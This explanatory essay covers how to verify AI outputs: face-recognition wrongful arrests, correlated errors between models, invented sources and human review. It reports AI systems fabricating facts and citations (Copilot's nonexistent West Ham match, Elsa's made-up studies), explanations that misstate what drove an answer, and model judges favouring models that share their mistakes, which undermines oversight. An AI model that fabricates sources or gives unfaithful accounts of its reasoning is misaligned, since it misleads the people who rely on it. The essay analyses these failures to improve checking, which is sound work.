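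Suppose the top candidate in a face search is the culprit half the time. A detective then compares the candidate's photograph with the security camera image and decides that they show the same man, as he would for 95% of true matches and 1% of men chosen at random. Using those rates, the likelihood ratio is 95/1, and his judgement would raise the chance of guilt from 50% to 99%. But the software returned this man because he looks like the man on camera, and the detective might accept 80% of innocent lookalikes. The ratio is then 95/80, or about 1.2, and the chance of guilt rises only to 54%.

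The detective could instead ask the man's employer for his time sheets. Suppose time sheets would show 60% of innocent candidates at work during the crime, but only 1% of culprits, perhaps because a colleague had clocked in for them.

| What the detective learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the match | – | 50% |
| The photographs look alike to him, if he forgets why the software chose the man | 95 | 99% |
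| The photographs look alike to him, if he takes that into account | 1.2 | 54% |
| Time sheets place the man at work | 1/60 | 1.6% |
| Time sheets do not place him at work | 2.5 | 71% |

The time sheets are useful even when they don't clear the man. They could have cleared him, so when they don't, they make the match more credible than a second look at the photographs does.

These probabilities are invented, but investigators do treat a second look at the photographs as confirmation. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026), a civil rights organisation, quotes a bank investigator's memo about Kimberlee Williams, whom face recognition software had suggested as a fraud suspect. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with images from the bank's cameras and recorded the result as an identification. Police in Maryland later had her arrested in Oklahoma for a crime she did not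 commit. Even professional face examiners have an average error rate of about 30% on simulated searches, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against police in Florida.

### A line-up built around a match

That lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The ACLU's claims about what followed are allegations, and the officers can contest them.

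An officer photographed the security footage with his phone, apparently from a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match". The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon, who denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024, another officer showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. A judge signed a warrant that August. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

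The ACLU argues that the manager's choice only repeated the software's error. The software had searched for a face like the culprit's. Police then put Dillon's photograph in a line-up with five "fillers", people known to be innocent, whom they chose for their resemblance to Dillon. Dillon was therefore probably the person in the line-up who looked most like the culprit, even though he was innocent, so a witness with a fairly good memory of the culprit's face would tend to pick him.

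A witness's pick from a line-up is weaker evidence if police suspected the man because of his face. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up, and pick somebody 50% of the time when he is not. If police suspect an innocent man because of his car, he should get a sixth of the mistaken picks in a fair six-person line-up. Witnesses would then choose him about 8% of the time, so a pick has a likelihood ratio of about 7. If police suspect him because he looks like the culprit, he might get four-fifths of the mistaken picks. Witnesses would then choose him 40% of the time, which reduces the ratio to 1.5. Starting from even odds, a pick raises the probability of guilt to 88% in the first case but only 60% in the second.

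The ACLU slightly overstates the point when it claims that the pick "merely repeats" the match, since that would require a ratio of exactly 1. A witness may remember a feature that the software missed and reject the lookalike. It is hard to know how often this happens, because police have less reason to arrest someone a witness has rejected, and without an arrest there is no known case. The ACLU reports that witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the 15 wrongful arrests it knows of, which shows that such line-ups can fail but not how often.

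O'Connell had better evidence than the line-up. The manager who made the identification had also told him that the culprit was a regular customer. This was one of the best reasons to doubt her identification, because the man she identified lives 300 miles away and was unlikely to be a regular. According to the ACLU, the warrant application included the identification but left out her remark about regular visits.

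It also left out the phone call and a search of licence plate cameras, which had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after. The search did not rule him out, since he could have borrowed a car or avoided the cameras. But if the cameras would have missed 30% of culprits from Fort Myers and recorded almost no innocent men who stayed at home, the result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.3, which would more than halve the odds of guilt.

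Other records might have identified the real culprit. He collected his food without ordering at the counter, so he had probably used the restaurant's app, which would link the order to a payment method, phone number or email address. The ACLU believes police never asked for those records or looked at footage of the man's earlier visits.

### "One tool in a large toolbox"

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office also ran the search that led to the arrest of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025, a man bought a car in a Jacksonville supermarket car park and later learned that it was stolen. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that software returned Richardson, who lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, as an 85% match to the seller. The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson out of a photo line-up.

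The sheriff's office replied to critics that face recognition was "just one tool in a large toolbox", according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. The office stressed that the brothers had viewed line-ups at separate times and that each had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. Prosecutors thought the match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

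This argument has some merit. Half an hour is much more than a glimpse, and a witness who remembers the seller well should be better at rejecting a lookalike. If each pick had a likelihood ratio of about 7, as in a fair line-up, two picks would raise even odds to about 52:1, a 98% chance of guilt. If the ratio were 1.5, as for a lookalike, they would raise the chance only to 69%. Even 69% is too high if a lookalike who fools one brother is especially likely to fool the other. Richardson also claims that the other men in the line-up looked nothing like him, which would have drawn both witnesses to his photograph.

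Police had used several tools, but the software match and both witness identifications all relied on Richardson's face. The sheriff's office also referred to "other information" without specifying it, and Reason found no investigative technique besides the line-ups. Richardson's time sheets showed that he was at work in North Carolina when the seller met the buyer. His lawyer tried for months to present this evidence, according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the case. He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

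Sheriff T.K. Waters said of Dillon's case that a detective would need "a lot more" than a face match. Richardson's case shows why the amount of evidence is a poor standard, since three agreeing opinions about a face can be weaker evidence than one record of where a man was.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent longer in jail on less evidence. Police were looking for a woman who had used false identification to steal from banks around Fargo, North Dakota, and a face search returned a photograph of Lipps from social media. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that the officer in charge apparently relied on the match and a basic comparison with her social media accounts and driving licence photograph. The additional pictures could only show what Lipps looked like and were not evidence that she had been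 in Fargo.

Marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail in Tennessee and about two in North Dakota, according to Wendela, in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes and other things in Tennessee during the thefts. Prosecutors dismissed the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. In September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and the detective who had requested the warrant. Her lawyers claim that no witness from the banks had identified her. The police chief has defended his department by pointing out that prosecutors found probable cause. But if the prosecutors relied on the same match, their finding was not independent evidence either.

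Sometimes police already have independent evidence and explain it away. In 2023, facial recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying several identity documents in his own name, including a driving licence with his photograph. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected that somebody at the state's motor vehicle department was helping Killinger, and arrested him for trespassing. The officer later testified that the match had needed corroboration and that there was none. His sergeant had told him to make the arrest so that they could check Killinger's fingerprints. Fingerprints are a good independent check on a face match, but police used them only after making an arrest that the check should have prevented.

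### What the count of known cases can show

The ACLU's 15 cases are a minimum, because a wrongful arrest becomes known only if somebody publicises it. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, for example, but her case became public only in April 2026. Nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful arrest either, since the United States has no national tally of all arrests that followed face searches.

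Wrongly arrested people may also have good reason to keep quiet. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another Jacksonville man, under the name "Nick", whose case a judge had ordered the authorities to expunge. Expungement protects an innocent person's reputation, but it also makes the mistake harder for researchers to find.

People can also disagree about what to count. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says no one should assume that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. In one sense it is right, since officers also relied on the line-ups. But a man in Charlotte was in a Jacksonville line-up only because of the software.

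### What courts and police rules count as corroboration

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered an arrest that police had made without a line-up. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* describes the case in detail. In August 2024, a man with a fake licence tried to cash a suspicious cheque in the town of Florence. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face search, which returned a police photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer swore that he had found the photograph with "investigative tools" and that it matched the bank's video, but he did not mention face recognition. Osorio spent 15 days in jail in January 2025, and prosecutors dropped the charges that May after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska.

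Osorio sued. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He compared trusting the software unquestioningly to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, although he accepted that the software was probably more reliable. Kilmer had cited an earlier case in which officers did not have to verify information in an FBI file. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work was different from doing nothing to corroborate an AI's conclusion.

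The ruling allows the lawsuit to continue but does not decide it. Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing, had asked for judgment on the pleadings, a decision based only on the written claims. At that stage the judge must treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. Meredith refused the request and also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from personal liability unless they violate clearly established rights. Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence differs from the allegations.

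The ruling leaves open how a court should treat a match followed by a contaminated line-up. Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit suggests that such a line-up can make a lawsuit much harder to win. In 2023, police put her photograph in a line-up after a face search, and a carjacking victim picked her. Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent ten hours in jail. Police later admitted she was the wrong suspect. A federal judge found the arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025 because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*.

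Detroit police no longer make arrests based on line-ups that came from a face search. The ACLU reports that Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a match followed by a photo line-up. These rules are more useful than the one in Jacksonville Beach, which treated face matches as "strictly investigative leads" but, according to the ACLU, did not specify what further evidence officers needed. An officer could follow that rule and still arrest the wrong man because a witness picked the machine's match from a line-up.

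### Machines that check machines

Using a second model to check the first raises the same problem. Suppose two language models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, the second model would agree with 80% of the first model's right answers and 6.7% of its wrong ones. Agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 12, raising the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 98%.

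Real models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes even when they shared neither.

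Suppose the second model also fails on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong, because hard questions tend to be hard for both. If it gives the same wrong answer on 60% of these shared failures, it agrees with 36% of the first model's errors. To keep its overall accuracy at 80%, it must agree with 90% of the first model's right answers. The likelihood ratio of agreement then falls from 12 to 2.5, and about one in 11 of the answers the models agree on would be wrong, instead of one in 49.

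*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. An agency that replaces its checking model with a more accurate one may therefore gain less than the improvement in accuracy suggests.

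Agreement between two runs of the same model is weak evidence too. In the February 2026 test, in which models answered each SimpleQA question twice, agreement had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 2.3 for Grok 4 and only 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. A check with a ratio of 2.7 is worth running if it takes little time and money, but a hospital that treated it as a second opinion from an independent expert would be far too confident.

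Even two models that never made the same mistake could both be wrong if they had the same faulty input. For example, a transcript might have "fifty milligrams" where the doctor said "fifteen", and the first model might copy that dose into the clinical note. A second model that compares the note with the transcript can catch a symptom that the first model invented, but it will miss the wrong dose because the two documents match. Someone who listened to the recording could catch the error. So could a pharmacist with a record of the patient's existing prescription, even if nobody had kept the recording.

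## Outputs that cannot be checked

A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose in a clinical note because the patient's prescriptions are on record. If the same note includes a statement that the patient has never considered suicide, and nobody kept the recording of the appointment, there may be nothing to compare that statement with.

An output is verifiable if the person using it has the material and time to find out whether it is true. This depends on the user as well as the output. A doctor who can open the laboratory's report can verify a blood test result in a model's summary, but a paramedic without access to the report can't.

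An unverified output is one nobody has checked, though somebody might be able to. If a model generates the claim that a suspect owns a red car, the claim is unverified until an officer looks up the registration. Neither "unverified" nor "unverifiable" means false, and being unable to check a claim is not evidence for or against it.

### Intentions and future acts

Sometimes a person has to decide with no ground truth to check an AI output against. This is common when the output is about what somebody wants, whose side he is on or what he will do, including labels that mark people as militants in war.

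Suppose software gives a prisoner a 30% chance of committing a violent crime within two years of release. The parole board has to decide now. If it keeps him in prison, nobody will find out what he would have done after release, just as when a judge denies bail. Even if the board releases him and he attacks someone, a single case can't show that the figure was wrong. Testing the scores requires the outcomes of many released prisoners.

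Intentions can't be checked directly, so courts infer them from acts and words that witnesses and documents can establish, and the defendant can dispute each one. An agency can hold a model to a similar standard by having it report only facts of this kind. For example, the model could report that a man bought 50 kilograms of fertiliser on May 3, which can be checked against the shop's records, but not that he is planning an attack. The investigator may still draw the wrong conclusion from the purchase, because the man may be a farmer, but other people can see how she reached it.

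### Evidence that nobody kept

Suppose software listens to a consultation and writes "no chest pain" in the note, and the clinic then deletes the recording. The doctor who signs the note that afternoon may remember the conversation. A cardiologist who reads the note a year later can't tell whether the patient denied chest pain, nobody raised the subject, or the software misheard. Asking the patient may help, but a patient who has since had a heart attack may remember the consultation differently.

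After the recording is deleted, the cardiologist can still look up a prescription or a blood test. The part of the note she can't check is mostly the patient's own account. That is also where the two commercial scribes tested on simulated consultations copied most of an interpreter's mistakes. The researchers could count these errors because they knew what each speaker had said, but a clinic that deletes its recordings can't repeat the count on its own notes.

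Recordings contain intimate details that could be stolen, which is a good reason to delete them. A clinic could address much of this concern by keeping each recording only until the doctor has signed the note and the patient has had time to read it. With patients' consent, it could also keep a random sample for longer to measure how often the notes are wrong.

### Checks that take too long

In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs, gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. One employee told CNN that if Elsa condensed 20 pages of research on a drug into a paragraph, there was "no way to know" whether it had misrepresented or missed something important (quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy, *News items*, 2025).

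In principle, the employee could verify the summary by reading the 20 pages. A reviewer with five minutes can't do that, and one with enough time hardly needs the summary.

Omissions can also take much longer to check for than false statements. If the summary states that four patients developed liver damage and gives a page number, the reviewer can check that in a minute. To find out whether the summary left out a fifth patient or a different side effect, she may have to read everything the summary covers, which can be impractical.

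Whether an output can be checked depends partly on the time available. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to decide can't check whether software has correctly identified an aircraft as hostile, though investigators can check the same output the following week, too late to help the crew or the passengers.

### Relying on a good average record

People often rely on results they can't check one by one. A doctor doesn't repeat every blood test, because she trusts the laboratory's record on regular tests of samples with known contents. If 99% of the statements checked in an AI scribe's notes were correct, it seems reasonable to give the next statement about a 99% chance of being true. Refusing to use the software could also make things worse. A tired doctor's notes from memory are no easier to check, and if 3% of her statements are wrong, using her notes instead triples the number of errors.

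The main difficulty is that a system's record is normally based on outputs that somebody could check. Suppose a system produces 10,000 statements and staff can check 9,000 of them.

| | Statements | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff can check | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| Staff can't check | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |

The hospital would see only the first row and might apply its 1% to the statements in the second. These numbers are invented, but the two groups could easily differ. Unlike a dose, which is usually a plain number and appears in other records, a patient's description of her mood is recorded nowhere else and is easier to get wrong.

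Checking a random sample solves this problem when the evidence exists but people discard it or lack time to use it. If a clinic keeps the recordings of randomly chosen consultations and has someone compare every statement with the audio, the resulting error rate covers the kinds of statement that its doctors normally can't check. The laboratory's known samples serve the same purpose.

Checking a sample of outputs cannot help if nobody ever learns the correct answers. A vendor might claim that software identifies members of an armed group with 95% accuracy. If the test labels came from analysts' earlier judgements, that figure measures how often the software agrees with those analysts, whose mistakes it may have learned.

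Even if software is usually right, someone it wrongly labels as hostile may have no way to show that he is an exception. A man accused of being in a particular shop can produce time sheets that place him elsewhere, but he has nothing comparable to disprove a claim that he is hostile. This problem matters less for a clinical note, which the patient and the clinic both want to be accurate, than for an arrest or an air strike. A measured record can therefore justify relying on a scribe for statements that nobody will check individually, provided that the error rate is low enough for the decision. It can't justify detaining or attacking someone because of a claim about his loyalties for which no real record exists.

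### Why an invented source is dangerous

Readers usually take a citation as a sign that the writer looked something up, which is often sensible when the writer is human. Suppose people cite a specific source for 80% of their true claims and 5% of their false ones. A citation then has a likelihood ratio of 16, so it raises the chance that a claim is true from 50% to 94%. If a model cites a source for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones, the ratio is about 1.06, and a citation raises the chance only from 50% to 51%. A reader who trusts the model's citations as much as a person's will be far too confident in its claims.

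Precise details can have the same effect without a formal citation, as happened in Birmingham in 2025. Aston Villa was due to play the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv on November 6. On October 16, a safety advisory group that includes the city council and the police advised against admitting Maccabi's supporters. West Midlands Police had recommended this.

The police later told the group, in a written report on the risks, that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, and named the competition. The head of the police inspectorate confirmed in a letter to the government that there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) quotes an interviewee who called it "an AI hallucination".

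In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error to a search the intelligence manager made on September 5 with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The officer planning the operation received the result by email that day and put it in his plan. The intelligence manager presented the result at a meeting of senior officers on September 17, and it then went into the report, dated October 23. Each new document made the match look better established, although nobody had added evidence. Anyone could have disproved it in a minute by checking West Ham's fixture list.

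The police were slow to find the source of the error. In December, Guildford told members of parliament that the match had come from "social media scraping". On January 6, 2026, he told them that it had come from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Three days later, he learned that Copilot had been used and wrote to correct his evidence. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead members, but criticises him for not looking into the matter properly before answering. It adds that the use of Copilot appears to have been unauthorised.

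The advisory group received the claim about the invented match eight days after advising against admitting the fans, so the claim did not cause the original decision. However, it had been in the police plan since September, and the group was supposed to use the report to consider the question afresh. Other Copilot results may have mattered more. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the force's key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and a letter the police sent the group's chair six days before the decision contained information from an AI search. The committee relied partly on confidential evidence for this, so outsiders can't tell exactly which claims it means.

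Not all the inaccuracies came from AI. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". The force's records of a video meeting with Dutch commanders gave about 2,000. The commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Nobody recorded the meeting, and the British officer who attended threw away his handwritten notes after typing them into an email. The inspectors therefore could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told the British, whereas the West Ham match could have been checked but was not.

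The police complaints watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

### Elsa's studies and the FDA's reply

Invented sources can waste the time of people who try to check them. In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer described how Elsa produced what looked like a quotation from the agency's own guidance to industry. It was so believable that colleagues searched the FDA's network for the document. The reviewer stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies that cite such guidance.

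Failing to find a document doesn't alone prove that it doesn't exist, since it may be filed elsewhere or under another title. A model can invent a reference in seconds, but an expert may need half an hour to be sure that it is invented.

Three current or former FDA employees told CNN that Elsa made up studies, according to Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. One said that anything staff didn't have time to double-check was "unreliable". Employees also said it got simple questions wrong, such as how many drugs of a certain type the agency had approved for children. In *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), however, some staff said they had found the tool accurate and helpful. These accounts show that Elsa sometimes fabricated sources, but not how often.

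The FDA replied that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version. When Gizmodo asked what CNN had got wrong, the agency's spokesman didn't answer. But a spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told NOTUS that everyone familiar with language models knows they "inherently hallucinate", and that the agency had therefore introduced safeguards, disclaimers and training.

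A month earlier, the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, had made the stronger claim that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He was speaking at a conference, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025). He later clarified that Elsa could hallucinate when staff used it without a document library. By July he was acknowledging that Elsa, like other language models, "could potentially hallucinate", according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*.

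Walsh was right to separate the two uses. A reviewer who gives Elsa a document can check the answer against it, which isn't possible when the answer comes from the model's training. But even if a model must cite a document, the cited page may not support its claim.

The FDA has since launched Elsa 4.0, which can search the web and large collections of documents. The agency says human experts verify the inputs, the analysis and how staff use the outputs, but its announcement gives no error rate. The law firm Hogan Lovells says it is still unclear to what extent the tool may invent citations.

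### Explanations

A user who can't check an answer may ask the model to explain it. The explanation is also generated text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output.

Suppose a referral letter ends with "I suspect pneumonia", and a model that reads the letter and the test results also suggests pneumonia. Its explanation mentions the fever and the shadow on the X-ray, but not the doctor's guess. To test whether the guess affected the answer, an engineer can delete it and run the case again. If the model now suggests a blood clot, the guess influenced the first answer, and the explanation was incomplete at best. Without this test, the hospital might have treated the model's answer as a second opinion when it largely repeated the doctor's guess.

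Written reasoning can still help a model. Spelling out a word, for example, helped DeepSeek-R1 count the letters. But even when some written steps help, the text may leave out something that affected the answer. An explanation can also be faithful to bad reasoning, or unfaithful even though the answer is correct.

Explanations may still be useful if they help people notice mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested this with people recruited online and 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had low confidence. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. The model gave reasons for both answers although at most one could be right, so at least half of its explanations argued for a wrong answer.

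| | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| People without help | 28.4% |
| People who saw two answers with explanations | 38.3% |
| The model alone | 37.7% |

People improved by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model answered correctly. On those it got wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The explanations therefore did little to help people catch errors. Participants always saw answers and explanations together, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed on their own. Specialists working in their own field might also do better.

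A safer way to use an explanation is to treat it as a list of further claims to check. If a model's output gives "a nodule in the upper left lung" as a reason for suspecting cancer, a radiologist can check the scan for that nodule, whether or not it had anything to do with the model's answer.

### Quoted passages

Engineers can make an output easier to check by building the evidence into it. A model that uses retrieval can attach a quotation from the documents it finds to each sentence of its answer. A simple program, with no language model, then looks for each quotation in the cited document and blocks the sentence if the quotation is missing. This check would have stopped the guidance that Elsa invented.

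A real quotation can still fail to support the sentence it accompanies. For example, a summary might state that a drug is safe in pregnancy and quote a trial report: "No adverse effects occurred in pregnant participants." The quotation is exact, but the next line of the report shows that the trial had only two pregnant participants. A reviewer has to read the surrounding text to notice this, so the link should open the document at the quoted passage instead of showing the quotation alone.

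A passage that supports a claim does not rule out a contradictory one elsewhere. This is how most of the answers based on contradictory sources got past Hintsanen's gate. Searching for evidence against each claim would be a better test than searching again for supporting evidence.

Even a fairly low failure rate makes at least one bad citation likely in a long document. If one citation in ten fails to support its sentence, and the failures are independent, a report with 30 cited sentences has a 96% chance of containing at least one such citation. A label such as "all claims cited" would be true of that report but wouldn't show readers which sentence to doubt.

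### Testing one claim at a time

A single judgement on a whole report can hide a false sentence among true ones. Software can instead split the report into short claims and compare each with the source. For example, "The patient has had migraines since 2019 and takes no medication" becomes one claim about migraines, one about the year and one about medication. Farquhar and colleagues also split biographies into claims, but tested whether the model would repeat each claim rather than whether a document supported it.

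Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims have no support, and a checking program flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 16 unsupported claims and 49 supported ones. If a reviewer checks all 65 and corrects the unsupported ones, 4 unsupported claims remain, so the error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. The reviewer reads 65 claims instead of 1,000, though about three-quarters of those 65 need no correction.

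Splitting can also change the meaning, for example by turning "She has no pain when resting" into "she has no pain". And because the program examines only what the summary contains, it can't find omissions. To look for those, it has to split the source into claims and check which important ones are missing from the summary.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this approach helps with some kinds of questions but not with detecting deception. In another part of their experiment, GPT-5 mini broke questions into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on factual questions that required a search and by 25 points on questions about long texts, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but missed whether someone in it was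 deceiving the others. The samples were small, but the pattern makes sense because a person can mean to mislead while saying only true things.

### Keeping the input and recording its origin

Catching errors in the transcript behind a note requires the recording, and ideally a link from each sentence of the note to the relevant seconds of audio. The doctor can then hear what the patient said about chest pain without listening to the whole consultation. If the software can't link "no chest pain" to any moment in the recording, that is a useful warning.

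A recording shows what someone said, but the statement itself may be false. A patient may not want to admit how much he drinks, and a caller whose phone the army has tapped may be lying. Keeping the recording lets reviewers distinguish the model's errors from the speaker's false statements, but they need other evidence to identify those false statements.

When information passes between several people, each item also needs a record of where it came from (its provenance). A useful record lists the original source, the tool and query, the date, and who has checked the item, if anyone, and how. In Birmingham, it might have read "Copilot search, September 5, last UK match, not checked". If that record had stayed with the West Ham match through the email, the plan and the report, the officer who wrote the report would have known he still had to look it up. Guildford would also have had the right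 answer before his first appearance in parliament.

The log entry has to give the claim's original source. Listing the match as "from the intelligence manager" would have been accurate, but it would have given readers more reason to trust the claim.

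## Human review of machine outputs

Marking a claim "not checked" helps only if somebody then checks it. Hospitals, police forces and armies often promise that a person will review an output before anyone acts on it, and some laws require such a review. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on the resources they have.

### What a reviewer needs

To act as a safeguard, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the output, time to examine it, the competence to recognise an error and the authority to reject the output. A radiologist who has the scan, ten minutes, years of training and final authority over the diagnosis has all four. A nurse who sees only the words "high risk of sepsis" and a button marked "accept" may have the competence, but has no independent evidence to check and no way to reject the output.

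*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on software that writes programs, warns that a workflow can include a person who sees only part of the relevant information, comes in after the decision, lacks the resources to check or can't stop the process. Someone with any of these limits can approve an output but can't properly review it. The workflow still records that a person approved every output.

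A competent reviewer knows which check would expose an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a model that wrote programs. They felt confident but missed faults that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. A doctor makes the same mistake if she rereads a drafted note to see whether it sounds right. Comparing the dose with the prescription would take less time and could reveal an error.

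### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead to an error of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, or an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a radiologist may diagnose a cancer that isn't there because software marked the spot, or overlook a visible tumour because the software marked nothing.

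Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

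An experiment on automation bias has to give participants enough evidence to notice the system's error, because relying on a system that is usually right is reasonable when they have no other evidence.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues studied automation bias using pictures of aircraft. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the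 answer against a guide.

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer, and members of the public had an 18.2% chance. The paper's lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% adjust for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Military training might, but the experiment didn't test it separately, and the public took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

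Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was common, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They counted every failure to switch to the AI's correct answer as aversion. The number of rounds in the calculation suggests that this included participants who had chosen that answer before they saw the advice, so the figures can't be read as the share of people who distrusted the AI.

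### Doctors given wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspected cancer. The radiologists believed an AI product had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated the AI. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

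| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the image, the training and the authority to disagree, yet even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show their accuracy without suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect how much the right suggestions helped. In a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include this comparison, wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy significantly below its baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

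Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without access. Algorithm aversion or inexperience in questioning a model could explain why access helped so little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they are also trained in AI.

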